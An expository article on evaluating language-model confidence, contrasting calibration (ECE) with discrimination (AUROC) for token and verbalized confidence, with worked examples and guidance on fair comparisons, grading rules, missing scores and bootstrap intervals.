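# Discrimination versus calibration when comparing a language model's confidence channels

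## Calibration, discrimination and two ways to read a model's confidence

A large language model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It has two main uses. A person may read it as a probability and decide how far to rely on the answer. A system may withhold every answer whose score is below a threshold, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction.

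These uses require different properties of the score. Reading it as a probability requires calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 80% should be right. Choosing which answers to withhold requires discrimination, which means that right answers should get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the exact values. A score can have either property without the other. There is more than one way to get a confidence score from a language model, and the best calibrated way may not be the one that best separates right answers from wrong.

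### Token confidence and verbalized confidence

In an evaluation, the model answers a question, and a human or automatic grader checks the answer against a reference and records a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer also has a confidence score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, write the score as c and the label as z. Calibration and discrimination depend only on the pairs (c, z), not on the subject of the question or the wording of the answer.

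A confidence channel is a way of obtaining c. One such channel, token confidence, comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low on this measure just because they are long, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6.

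Both figures measure how strongly the model favors this string of words after this stretch of text, which is not strictly the probability that the answer is true. In an example from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so each string gets a lower score than the answer they share should. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

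Verbalized confidence is a score that the model states in its output. The prompt may ask for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, or for a phrase, from "almost certain" down to "almost no chance", which the researcher maps to a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took one such mapping from a survey of 123 people. This channel needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that it is also the channel users see. They count hedging and refusals as a further, implicit signal, and other researchers measure how often repeated answers agree, but researchers have argued most about how token and verbalized confidence compare.

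### Calibration

A channel is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence value c that occurs,

P(right | c) = c.

A channel is calibrated if, among the answers with confidence c, a share c is right. Calibration is a property of many answers together. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives statements a probability of 0.7. One such statement proving false doesn't show that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but if only 25 of 10,000 independent statements prove true, something is badly wrong. A channel is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

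The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n(b) in its bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|, summed over the bins b.

Zero is the best value. The formula takes absolute gaps, so overconfident and underconfident bins do not cancel out, but the total does not show whether the errors came from overconfidence or underconfidence. Most importantly here, it also does not show whether accuracy differed between bins.

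### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged, even though either would make calibrated scores miscalibrated. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

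Calibration and discrimination are independent properties. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it has no discrimination. Its right and wrong answers all have the same score, so no threshold can withhold the wrong ones without withholding every answer. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, calls this trick of replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy "absurd".

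Suppose the same model gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. A threshold of 0.985 removes all the errors and keeps all the right answers, so discrimination is perfect. Calibration is very poor because the answers at 0.98 are never right, and ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.40. If the bins are a tenth wide, both scores fall in the same bin, which hides the separation and changes ECE only slightly, to 0.386. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the same example with confidences of 100% and 99%.

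Weather forecasters and psychologists studying judgment drew this distinction long before language models existed. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 that is a close forerunner of ECE. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided forecast error into separate terms for "reliability" (calibration) and "resolution" (which is related to discrimination). However, "reliability" is not always used to mean calibration. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, list it among the names for discrimination.

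The word "calibration" causes similar confusion in work on language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense open with two models that are each right 90% of the time. One flags its errors, while the other's errors look just like its right answers. They call this a difference in calibration, but it is a difference in discrimination. By their own definition, the two models need not differ in calibration, because a model that is right 90% of the time and states 0.9 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet flags none of its errors.

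They also hold that ranking is less useful for deployment than meaningful numbers. That seems right when a person reads the score and has no other information. It is much less convincing for a system that abstains, because its operator can use labelled answers to choose the threshold, which need not be meaningful as a probability.

Poor calibration is also often easier to fix than poor discrimination, provided that someone has labelled answers to questions of the kind the system will face. Recalibration uses a function fitted on those answers to map raw scores to observed accuracies. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it cut the ECE of verbalized confidence in four models from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. The AUROC of verbalized confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated score based on the models'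 log-probabilities, and a function that preserves the order of the scores cannot close that gap.

Cases close to these extremes occur in practice. Wang and colleagues sampled stated confidence from three open models on a set of training problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers, like right ones, were concentrated near the top of the scale. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracts the squared difference between confidence and correctness. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They argue that the model learned to shift its stated confidence among a few common values until the average matched its accuracy, without learning which answers were wrong. On this account, training moved the model's confidence much closer to the constant score of 0.6.

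Two measurements of token confidence can also have nearly the same calibration error but differ in discrimination. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its label fixed and read the token probabilities twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, ECE was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the full prompt, while AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The ECE values were nearly equal even though the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the full prompt.

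### How fine-tuning made the channel a live question

Early calibration studies of these models mostly used token probabilities, with good reason. Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which rewards probabilities that match frequencies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The probabilities that the pre-trained model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse.

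The main suspected cause is preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on judgments of which answers are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Tian and colleagues explain that RLHF's objective pushes probability toward the most preferred answers, whereas pre-training would match each possible answer's probability to its relative frequency. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method, has a related flaw according to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), because it rewards a model for making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and the absolute probabilities can drift. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation. It compared three versions of one model and found that the base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than the version that had also gone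 through DPO.

RLHF may harm calibration largely by changing the scale of a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment, which flattens the probabilities by a fixed amount, largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might cause problems that no temperature adjustment could fix.

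With the chat models of 2023, however, token probabilities were often unavailable and their reliability was in doubt, so Tian and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, often cutting ECE by half. They estimated those probabilities from how often an answer recurred in ten samples, which is a substitute for token confidence as defined above. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.049 against 0.074), but the sampled probabilities had the larger area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered (0.915 against 0.839). Some of that second difference may come from the answers themselves, since the sampling method used the most common of ten answers and the verbal method used a single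 stated guess.

Later work has not settled the matter. Kim and Kang note that researchers usually ask which channel is better calibrated and reach different conclusions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### A running example

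The table gives invented data for 20 answers, 12 of them right. Both channels score the same 20 answers but divide them differently.

| Channel | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Token | 0.99 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Token | 0.90 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

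Verbalized confidence matches accuracy at both of its levels, so its ECE is 0. For token confidence the sum is ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.345, a very poor result. The model's average token confidence is 0.945, and it is right 60% of the time. Anyone choosing a channel by ECE would take the verbalized one without a second look. (Twenty real answers would be far too few to establish any of this; the example is small so that a reader can check the arithmetic by hand.)

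Suppose, though, that the system must use one of the channels to choose ten of the twenty questions to leave unanswered. It gives three wrong answers if it keeps the ten with the higher verbalized confidence, and one if it keeps the ten with the higher token confidence.

The token scores are useful only to someone who knows where to set the threshold. An operator who reads them as probabilities of being correct and accepts only answers scoring at least 0.8 will accept all twenty, including eight wrong ones. The same rule applied to the verbalized scores will reject every answer. The useful threshold for the token scores lies between 0.90 and 0.99, and finding it requires labelled answers.

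## Gathering answers, labels and scores for a fair comparison

In the running example, both channels scored the same 20 answers, so they could differ only in their scores. To get real data with this property, a researcher must first have the model answer every question and store the exact text of each answer. A grader then marks each stored answer right or wrong, once, without seeing any confidence score. Finally, the researcher attaches a token score and a verbalized score to each answer, so that each row of the table holds one answer, one label and two scores.

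A prompt that asks for a guess and a probability in one reply fits this scheme, because the guess becomes the stored answer. The alternative is to ask for the probability in a separate call. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first obtains an answer, then shows the model the question and that answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The request for confidence then can't change the answer, but the way the prompt presents the answer can change the confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same answer either as the model's own or as part of the user's message, and finds that models are more confident when it is presented as their own.

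The token score must also be computed on the model's own answer, not on the dataset's reference answer. Kim and Kang deliberately scored the reference answer to measure the effect of this mistake. Token AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783, because the model gave the reference an average probability of 0.460 when it had answered correctly and 0.105 when it had not. This gain depends on the answer key, which a deployed system does not have.

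### When each prompt brings its own answers

Comparing confidence channels can be unfair if each is evaluated on answers from a different prompt. A prompt that asks only for an answer and one that also asks for a confidence often produce different answers. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of African languages by Grimbly (2026), two such prompts yielded the same option on only 73% of questions.

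Differences in accuracy then pass for differences in confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for two models, and the same arithmetic holds for two prompts. If every answer has confidence q and a share a of the answers is right, then

ECE = |a − q|.

If two prompts both give a confidence of 0.9 on every question, the one with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.3 and the one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.2, even though they assign confidence identically. Yang and colleagues control for this difference in accuracy by comparing models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the data. A comparison of channels can control for accuracy without dropping any questions by measuring all the channels' confidence in the same answer to each question.

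Measures of abstention have the same weakness. Suppose one prompt gets 70% of questions right and its confidence scores are random. About 30% of its answers will be wrong, whatever share of questions the system answers. Another prompt gets only 50% right, but its scores are informative enough to cut the error rate to 35% on the more confident half. The first prompt still has the lower error rate on half the questions, because its answers are better, even though its scores are useless. AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers, but it depends on which answers are wrong. A prompt that adds a few wild guesses with low confidence can therefore raise AUROC while lowering accuracy.

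Someone choosing which of two complete systems to deploy can still compare them with their answers included, but that comparison doesn't show which channel has the better confidence scores.

### Missing scores

If a model exposes its probabilities, every answer has a token score, but an answer has a verbalized score only if a program can find a number in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how often that happened in small open models. For Mistral-7B under one prompt variant, the program found a confidence for 0.2% of answers on a sentiment test and 0.6% on a news-classification test. Under three other variants, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. Averaging over the variants would have given 60–70% and hidden the near-total failure under one of them, so they report the rate for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and exclude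 combinations below 80% from their averages for verbalized confidence.

The answers that drop out are not a random sample. In Grimbly's English data, the token prompt's answers were correct on 71% of the questions for which the verbalized reply could yield a score and on 48% of the others. Dropping failures can also change which prompt looks more accurate. On African-language questions where both replies were readable, accuracy was 36.5% for the verbalized prompt and 35.7% for the token prompt. When unreadable replies were counted as wrong, the figures were 33.4% and 35.4%.

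When a confidence score is missing, entering a 0 invents a score, and it also improves the channel's AUROC if most of the affected answers are wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this for up to 5.9% of questions. It is safer to compare the channels only on rows that have both scores, report how many rows were dropped and how accurate their answers were, and then test how much the missing data could change the result. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, runs this test by filling in every unreadable reply first in favor of its result and then against it.

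The lowest and highest AUROC that missing scores allow are easy to calculate. Suppose the readable scores give an AUROC of 0.70, and 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong answers have no score. Both scores exist for 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In the worst case, the right answer has the lower score in all the remaining pairs, and AUROC is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. In the best case, it has the higher score in all of them, and AUROC is about 0.73. If two channels differ by only 0.03, the missing scores could determine which has the higher AUROC.

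### The grading rule

Free-text answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, and the usual rules make different errors. Exact match accepts only an answer that equals a listed reference after minor clean-up, so it rejects many correct paraphrases. Containment also accepts an answer that contains a reference, so it accepts some wrong answers.

A stricter or more lenient rule changes accuracy, which enters ECE directly, while AUROC may hardly move. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), replacing a word-overlap rule with a language model as judge raised the share of answers graded correct from 25.9% to 54.6%, and the AUROC of an uncertainty score rose only from 0.571 to 0.599. (The word-overlap rule had also left 36.5% of answers as "ambiguous", so the judge did more than relax a threshold.)

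The effect on a comparison of channels is less predictable. Kim and Kang switched from a containment rule to exact match, which lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387. With token probabilities read after the bare question, the ECE difference between the channels changed by 0.181 on average, and the AUROC difference by 0.033. Token confidence was mostly below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to token confidence and further from verbalized confidence. When token probabilities were read in the prompt that had produced the answers, both channels were overconfident. Stricter grading raised both ECEs by a similar amount, so the ECE difference changed by only 0.005, while the AUROC difference changed by 0.027.

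Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader flips each label with probability p, a formula from Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, gives

noisy AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p.

With p = 0.1, channels at 0.75 and 0.70 fall to 0.70 and 0.66. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same.

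Labeling errors are worse when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score, because they can change how the channels rank. For example, some word-overlap rules penalize long answers, as does the product of token probabilities. A long correct answer can then get a low confidence score and be marked wrong, so the channel appears to have detected an error. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that answer length alone was a competitive "confidence score" under such rules but came last when language models graded the answers. The language-model judges also agreed best with human graders on 450 answers. However, a model that both judges answers and supplies confidence scores may make the same errors in both roles.

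Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, show what a bad label can cost. They held 141 answers and all the confidence scores fixed and changed only the labels. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers. By the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, the scoring rules that exact-match labels had selected looked 0.239 better than the raw stated confidence. Under human labels they were 0.103 worse. On a fresh set of questions the loss was 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The mechanism is not. Let a and b be two confidence scores for one answer, y its true label and s the grader's label. The grader shifts the difference between their squared errors by

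−2(a − b)(s − y).

A labeling error doesn't affect the comparison when the two scores are equal. When they differ, marking a correct answer wrong favors the lower score. In one case, a correct answer had scores of 0.72 and 1.00. Their squared errors are 0.078 and 0 with the true label, but 0.518 and 1 with the wrong label, so the labeling error makes 0.72 appear to be the better score by a wide margin.

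Researchers can also influence which method ranks best through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grading rule that most favored each of 14 uncertainty methods, and the share of datasets on which perplexity, a token-probability measure, ranked in the top three rose from 12.5% to 44.4%. They recommend averaging results over several judges. Researchers should choose the grading rule before they see how the channels perform.

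### Where to read the token score

The two readings of token confidence described earlier come from a larger experiment by Kim and Kang. They tested five open instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and four subjects of MMLU. Pairing each model with each dataset gives 20 settings, with 734 to 1,155 answers in each.

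One prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The reply gave the answer and the verbalized score, and string matching gave the label. All three stayed fixed across readings, and only the text before the answer changed. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
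| Token, after the question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence has a better average ECE than verbalized confidence in every context, by about the same margin. On AUROC, verbalized confidence is better by 0.134 when token confidence is measured after the bare question, but worse by 0.055 when it is measured in the prompt that produced the answer. Two research groups could therefore use the same answers, labels and stated confidences and still disagree about which channel ranks answers better, if they measured token confidence in different contexts.

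AUROC must have risen from 0.568 because the order of the answers changed, with right answers moving above wrong ones. The average token score also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732, but raising every score without changing their order would have left AUROC the same.

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability contributed nothing. The instruction plausibly helped because a model given only a question may be about to write a full sentence, so the probability of a short string depends partly on how the model would phrase its reply.

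The size of the effect varies with the model and the answer format. It appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but was smaller and had no consistent direction in models without instruction tuning. When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, the AUROC comparison moved by only 0.043 on average and the winner never changed. The study covers short English answers graded by string matching, mostly from models of 7–9 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. It doesn't show how large the effect is in closed models or long answers.

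When a system scores its own answers to decide which to give, Kim and Kang recommend reading token confidence in the prompt that produced the answer, since the system will use it there. Any threshold or recalibration has to come from the same prompt. In all 20 settings, a recalibration function fitted in one context gave worse Brier scores in the other.

### Paired intervals

The channel with the higher AUROC changed between the bare question and the producing prompt in 13 of the 20 settings. In 8 of those 13, the data supported a winner in both contexts. By ECE, the better channel changed in 8 settings, all with that support. The other five AUROC changes could be noise, so a comparison should name a better channel only when an interval for the difference excludes zero.

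A paired bootstrap gives such an interval. The researcher draws rows at random from the table, with replacement, until the new sample has as many rows as the original. Each drawn row keeps its label and both scores. The researcher computes both AUROCs on this sample, records the difference, and repeats the process many times. Kim and Kang used 10,000 repetitions. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded differences. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes DeLong's test, which estimates the uncertainty of the difference with a formula instead.

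Keeping each sample's two scores together matters because the same samples are usually easy or hard for both channels, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and the channels differ by 0.05. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.105, which includes zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.018 and the interval runs from 0.015 to 0.085. Comparing two separate intervals by eye ignores this correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain from pairing "free" for accuracy comparisons, since it takes no additional data.

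The number of wrong answers often limits precision more than the number of questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had 99 questions but only eight or nine errors per model. When they combined one model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers, the interval for the change in AUROC ran from −0.029 to 0.086. Rows that repeat the same question, for example in several languages, are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole questions. In 20 comparisons between equally good channels, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance. Kim and Kang did not correct for this, so their count of 8 is approximate.

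### What to record before computing anything

This list extends Kim and Kang's reporting checklist to cover missing scores and errors by the grader.

- The prompt and decoding settings that produced each answer, and the exact answer string.
- The grading rule, and how often it disagrees with human graders on samples of answers it marked right and of answers it marked wrong.
- The full prompt that elicited the stated confidence, its scale, and whether the request came with the answer or in a separate call. For a separate call, also whose answer the prompt said it was.
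- The full text before the answer when reading its token probabilities, including the chat template, and the formula that combines them.
- The number of answers without a score, for each model, dataset and prompt, with their accuracy and the rule for handling them.
- The metrics, the ECE bins, the comparisons to make, and whether the bootstrap draws answers or whole questions.

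## Measuring how well confidence ranks answers with AUROC

Verbalized and token confidence are often on different scales, so a comparison of how well they separate right answers from wrong ones should not depend on scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason.

### Counting pairs

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. A pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher score (a win), ½ if the scores are equal (a tie) and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher score (a loss). With R right answers and W wrong ones,

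AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (R × W).

The running example has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so there are 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each channel has two levels of confidence, so the number of wins is the number of right answers at the upper level times the number of wrong answers at the lower level.

| Channel | Wins | Ties | Losses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 7 × 5 = 35 | 7 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 46 | 5 × 3 = 15 | (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.604 |
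| Token | 9 × 7 = 63 | 9 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 30 | 3 × 1 = 3 | (63 + 15) / 96 = 0.8125 |

Token confidence is clearly better by this measure, although its ECE was 0.345 and that of verbalized confidence was 0.

AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which gives it its name. The curve tracks which answers are accepted as a threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest, with the share of wrong answers accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers accepted on the vertical axis. For token confidence, a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 accepts 1 of the 8 wrong answers and 9 of the 12 right ones, which gives the point (0.125, 0.75). The area under the straight lines from (0, 0) to this point and on to (1, 1) is 0.8125. The point for verbalized confidence is (0.375, 0.583), not far above the diagonal, where a score with no information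 would lie.

### Ties and scales with few values

Half credit for a tie is what choosing between the two answers by coin toss would earn on average. Some definitions leave it out. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prints a formula that counts only wins, which would give verbalized confidence an AUROC of 35/96, or 0.365, and a constant score an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. Standard software usually counts ties as half, so a paper's numbers may not follow its printed formula. When a channel has many ties, the rule used to compute the numbers is worth checking.

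Psychologists often use a related measure, gamma, which ignores ties and equals (wins − losses) / (wins + losses). *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the conversion gamma = 2 × AUROC − 1, which holds only when no scores are tied. In the running example, gamma is 0.91 for token confidence and 0.40 for verbalized confidence, but the conversion gives 0.625 and 0.21.

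These details matter for verbalized confidence because models use few distinct numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 distinct values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers.

If a share t of the pairs is tied, AUROC must lie between t/2 and 1 − t/2. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that MedGemma, a model for medical images and text, gave the same confidence for 96% of the bowel tissue images it classified. If that value was equally common among right and wrong answers, about 92% of pairs were tied and AUROC had to lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The measured values were 0.499 and 0.528 on two sets of images. The same model gave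 useful confidence when the prompt was restructured, so the failure came from the combination of model and prompt.

A coarse scale lowers AUROC only if finer scores would order the tied answers better than chance. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested this with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. They replaced a stated score, such as "95", with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the score becomes 88 + 4.5 = 92.5.

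This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630, but average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The new scores also reordered some answers that had not been tied, which may account for part of the gain. Token confidence had hardly any ties but reached only 0.623, so having many distinct values does not guarantee a good ranking.

### Which transformations change the ranking

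Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score, such as halving or squaring, leaves AUROC unchanged. A function with flat stretches can change AUROC because it turns wins and losses into ties. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against recalibrating by histogram binning before abstention. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value, so the choice among those answers becomes random.

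Changing the formula for token confidence can also change how answers rank. The two-token answer in the earlier example has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.60. An answer of four tokens with probability 0.75 each has a product of 0.32 and a geometric mean of 0.75. The shorter answer therefore ranks higher by product but lower by geometric mean.

A common slip concerns temperature scaling. People often say that it cannot affect AUROC because it only stretches or compresses the scores. That is true when it acts on the log-odds of a single confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, however, it usually acts on the logits of all the options, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Dividing every logit by a temperature T keeps the same option on top, but the confidence in that option depends on all its rivals:

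confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap / T)), summed over the rivals,

where each gap is the distance in logits between the top option and a rival. Consider two questions, A and B.

| Question | Rivals of the top option | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one, 2 logits behind | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| B | three, each 3.6 logits behind | 0.924 | 0.668 |

The model is more confident on B at T = 1 and on A at T = 2, with the order changing at about T = 1.46. This happens because a higher temperature gives each competing option a larger share of the probability, and B has three competing options while A has one. If the answer to A is right and the answer to B is wrong, raising the temperature past 1.46 makes the pair correctly ranked. With only two options per question, confidence depends on a single logit gap, so changing the temperature cannot change the order.

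Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Rabanser and Papernot expect few swaps, partly because two questions swap ranks only at isolated temperatures. This reason is weak because a pair can stay swapped at every temperature beyond the crossing point, as A and B do. Their experiments are better evidence. On a set of images in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved ECE but left performance under abstention largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues measured AUROC for 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually raised it, but tended to lower it for models whose fitted temperature was above 1. Overconfident models generally need a temperature above 1, so a researcher who rescales an overconfident language model's option logits should compute AUROC before and after. Results for image classifiers may not apply to language models.

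### Pooling easy and hard questions

Suppose that in the running example the ten answers with a token confidence of 0.99 all come from an easy dataset and the ten with 0.90 from a hard one. Within each dataset every answer has the same score, so AUROC is 0.5. When the datasets are pooled, AUROC is still 0.8125, because 66 of the 96 pairs compare answers from different datasets, and the right answer has the higher score in 63 of those. The
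 pooled AUROC therefore reflects the difference in difficulty between the datasets, not any ability to rank answers within them.

Pooling datasets can change a comparison between methods. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a trained confidence predictor had an AUROC of 0.88 on all the datasets pooled together, against 0.57 for the score that the model gave itself. Within one of the datasets, both had an AUROC of about 0.6, although the interval for the trained predictor was wide, from 0.5 to 0.7.

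Pooling can also hide how well confidence ranks answers within each dataset. Suppose the easy dataset still has 9 right answers and 1 wrong, and the hard one still has 3 right and 7 wrong. On the easy dataset, right answers now get a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.5. On the hard dataset, right answers now get 0.9 and wrong ones get 0.8. AUROC is 1 within each dataset but only 0.34 when they are pooled, because the easy dataset's right answers score below the hard dataset's wrong ones.

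The problem remains within a single dataset, because its questions also differ in difficulty. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a score that is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. Such a score would help a system decide which questions to attempt, but it would be useless for choosing among several answers to the same question. The paper studies the second use, so it compares right and wrong answers only within each question. Even a good predictor can look weak by that standard. For example, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of about 0.65 for a probe of a model's internal states in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

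Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for a system that will receive the same mixture of questions as the benchmark, since the system should decline the hard ones. But benchmark mixtures are seldom chosen to match the questions a system will receive, so it is safer to compute AUROC within each dataset and then average, as Kim and Kang did over their 20 settings. If the system will choose among several answers to a question, it is also safer to compare those answers with each other.

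### Comparing models that make different errors

When two confidence channels score the same answers, their AUROCs measure how well each separates the same correct answers from the same wrong ones. Different models make different errors, so each model's AUROC is measured on a different task. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that AUROCs from different models "cannot be directly compared".

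*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) uses an artificial experiment to show that AUROC can rise when a model becomes less accurate. The running example can reproduce this. If the three right answers with a token confidence of 0.90 become wrong and keep their scores, accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. There are now 9 right answers, all at 0.99, and 11 wrong ones, 10 at 0.90 and one at 0.99. AUROC rises from 0.8125 to (90 + 4.5) / 99, or 0.955.

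Galil and colleagues reply that a real model's confidence would change along with its answers, so the effect is unlikely outside artificial models. They add that the altered model's confidence scores are in fact more useful, because they show more clearly which answers to trust. The second reply is right about what AUROC measures, but it doesn't help someone who needs many right answers.

Sampling temperature is a more realistic test of the first reply. This setting controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, so unlike temperature scaling, it can change the answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran three open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUROC of token confidence rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in all six combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell. For the base version of Llama 3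 8B on TriviaQA, accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli explains that higher temperatures spread out the answers' probabilities, which separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly without adding knowledge.

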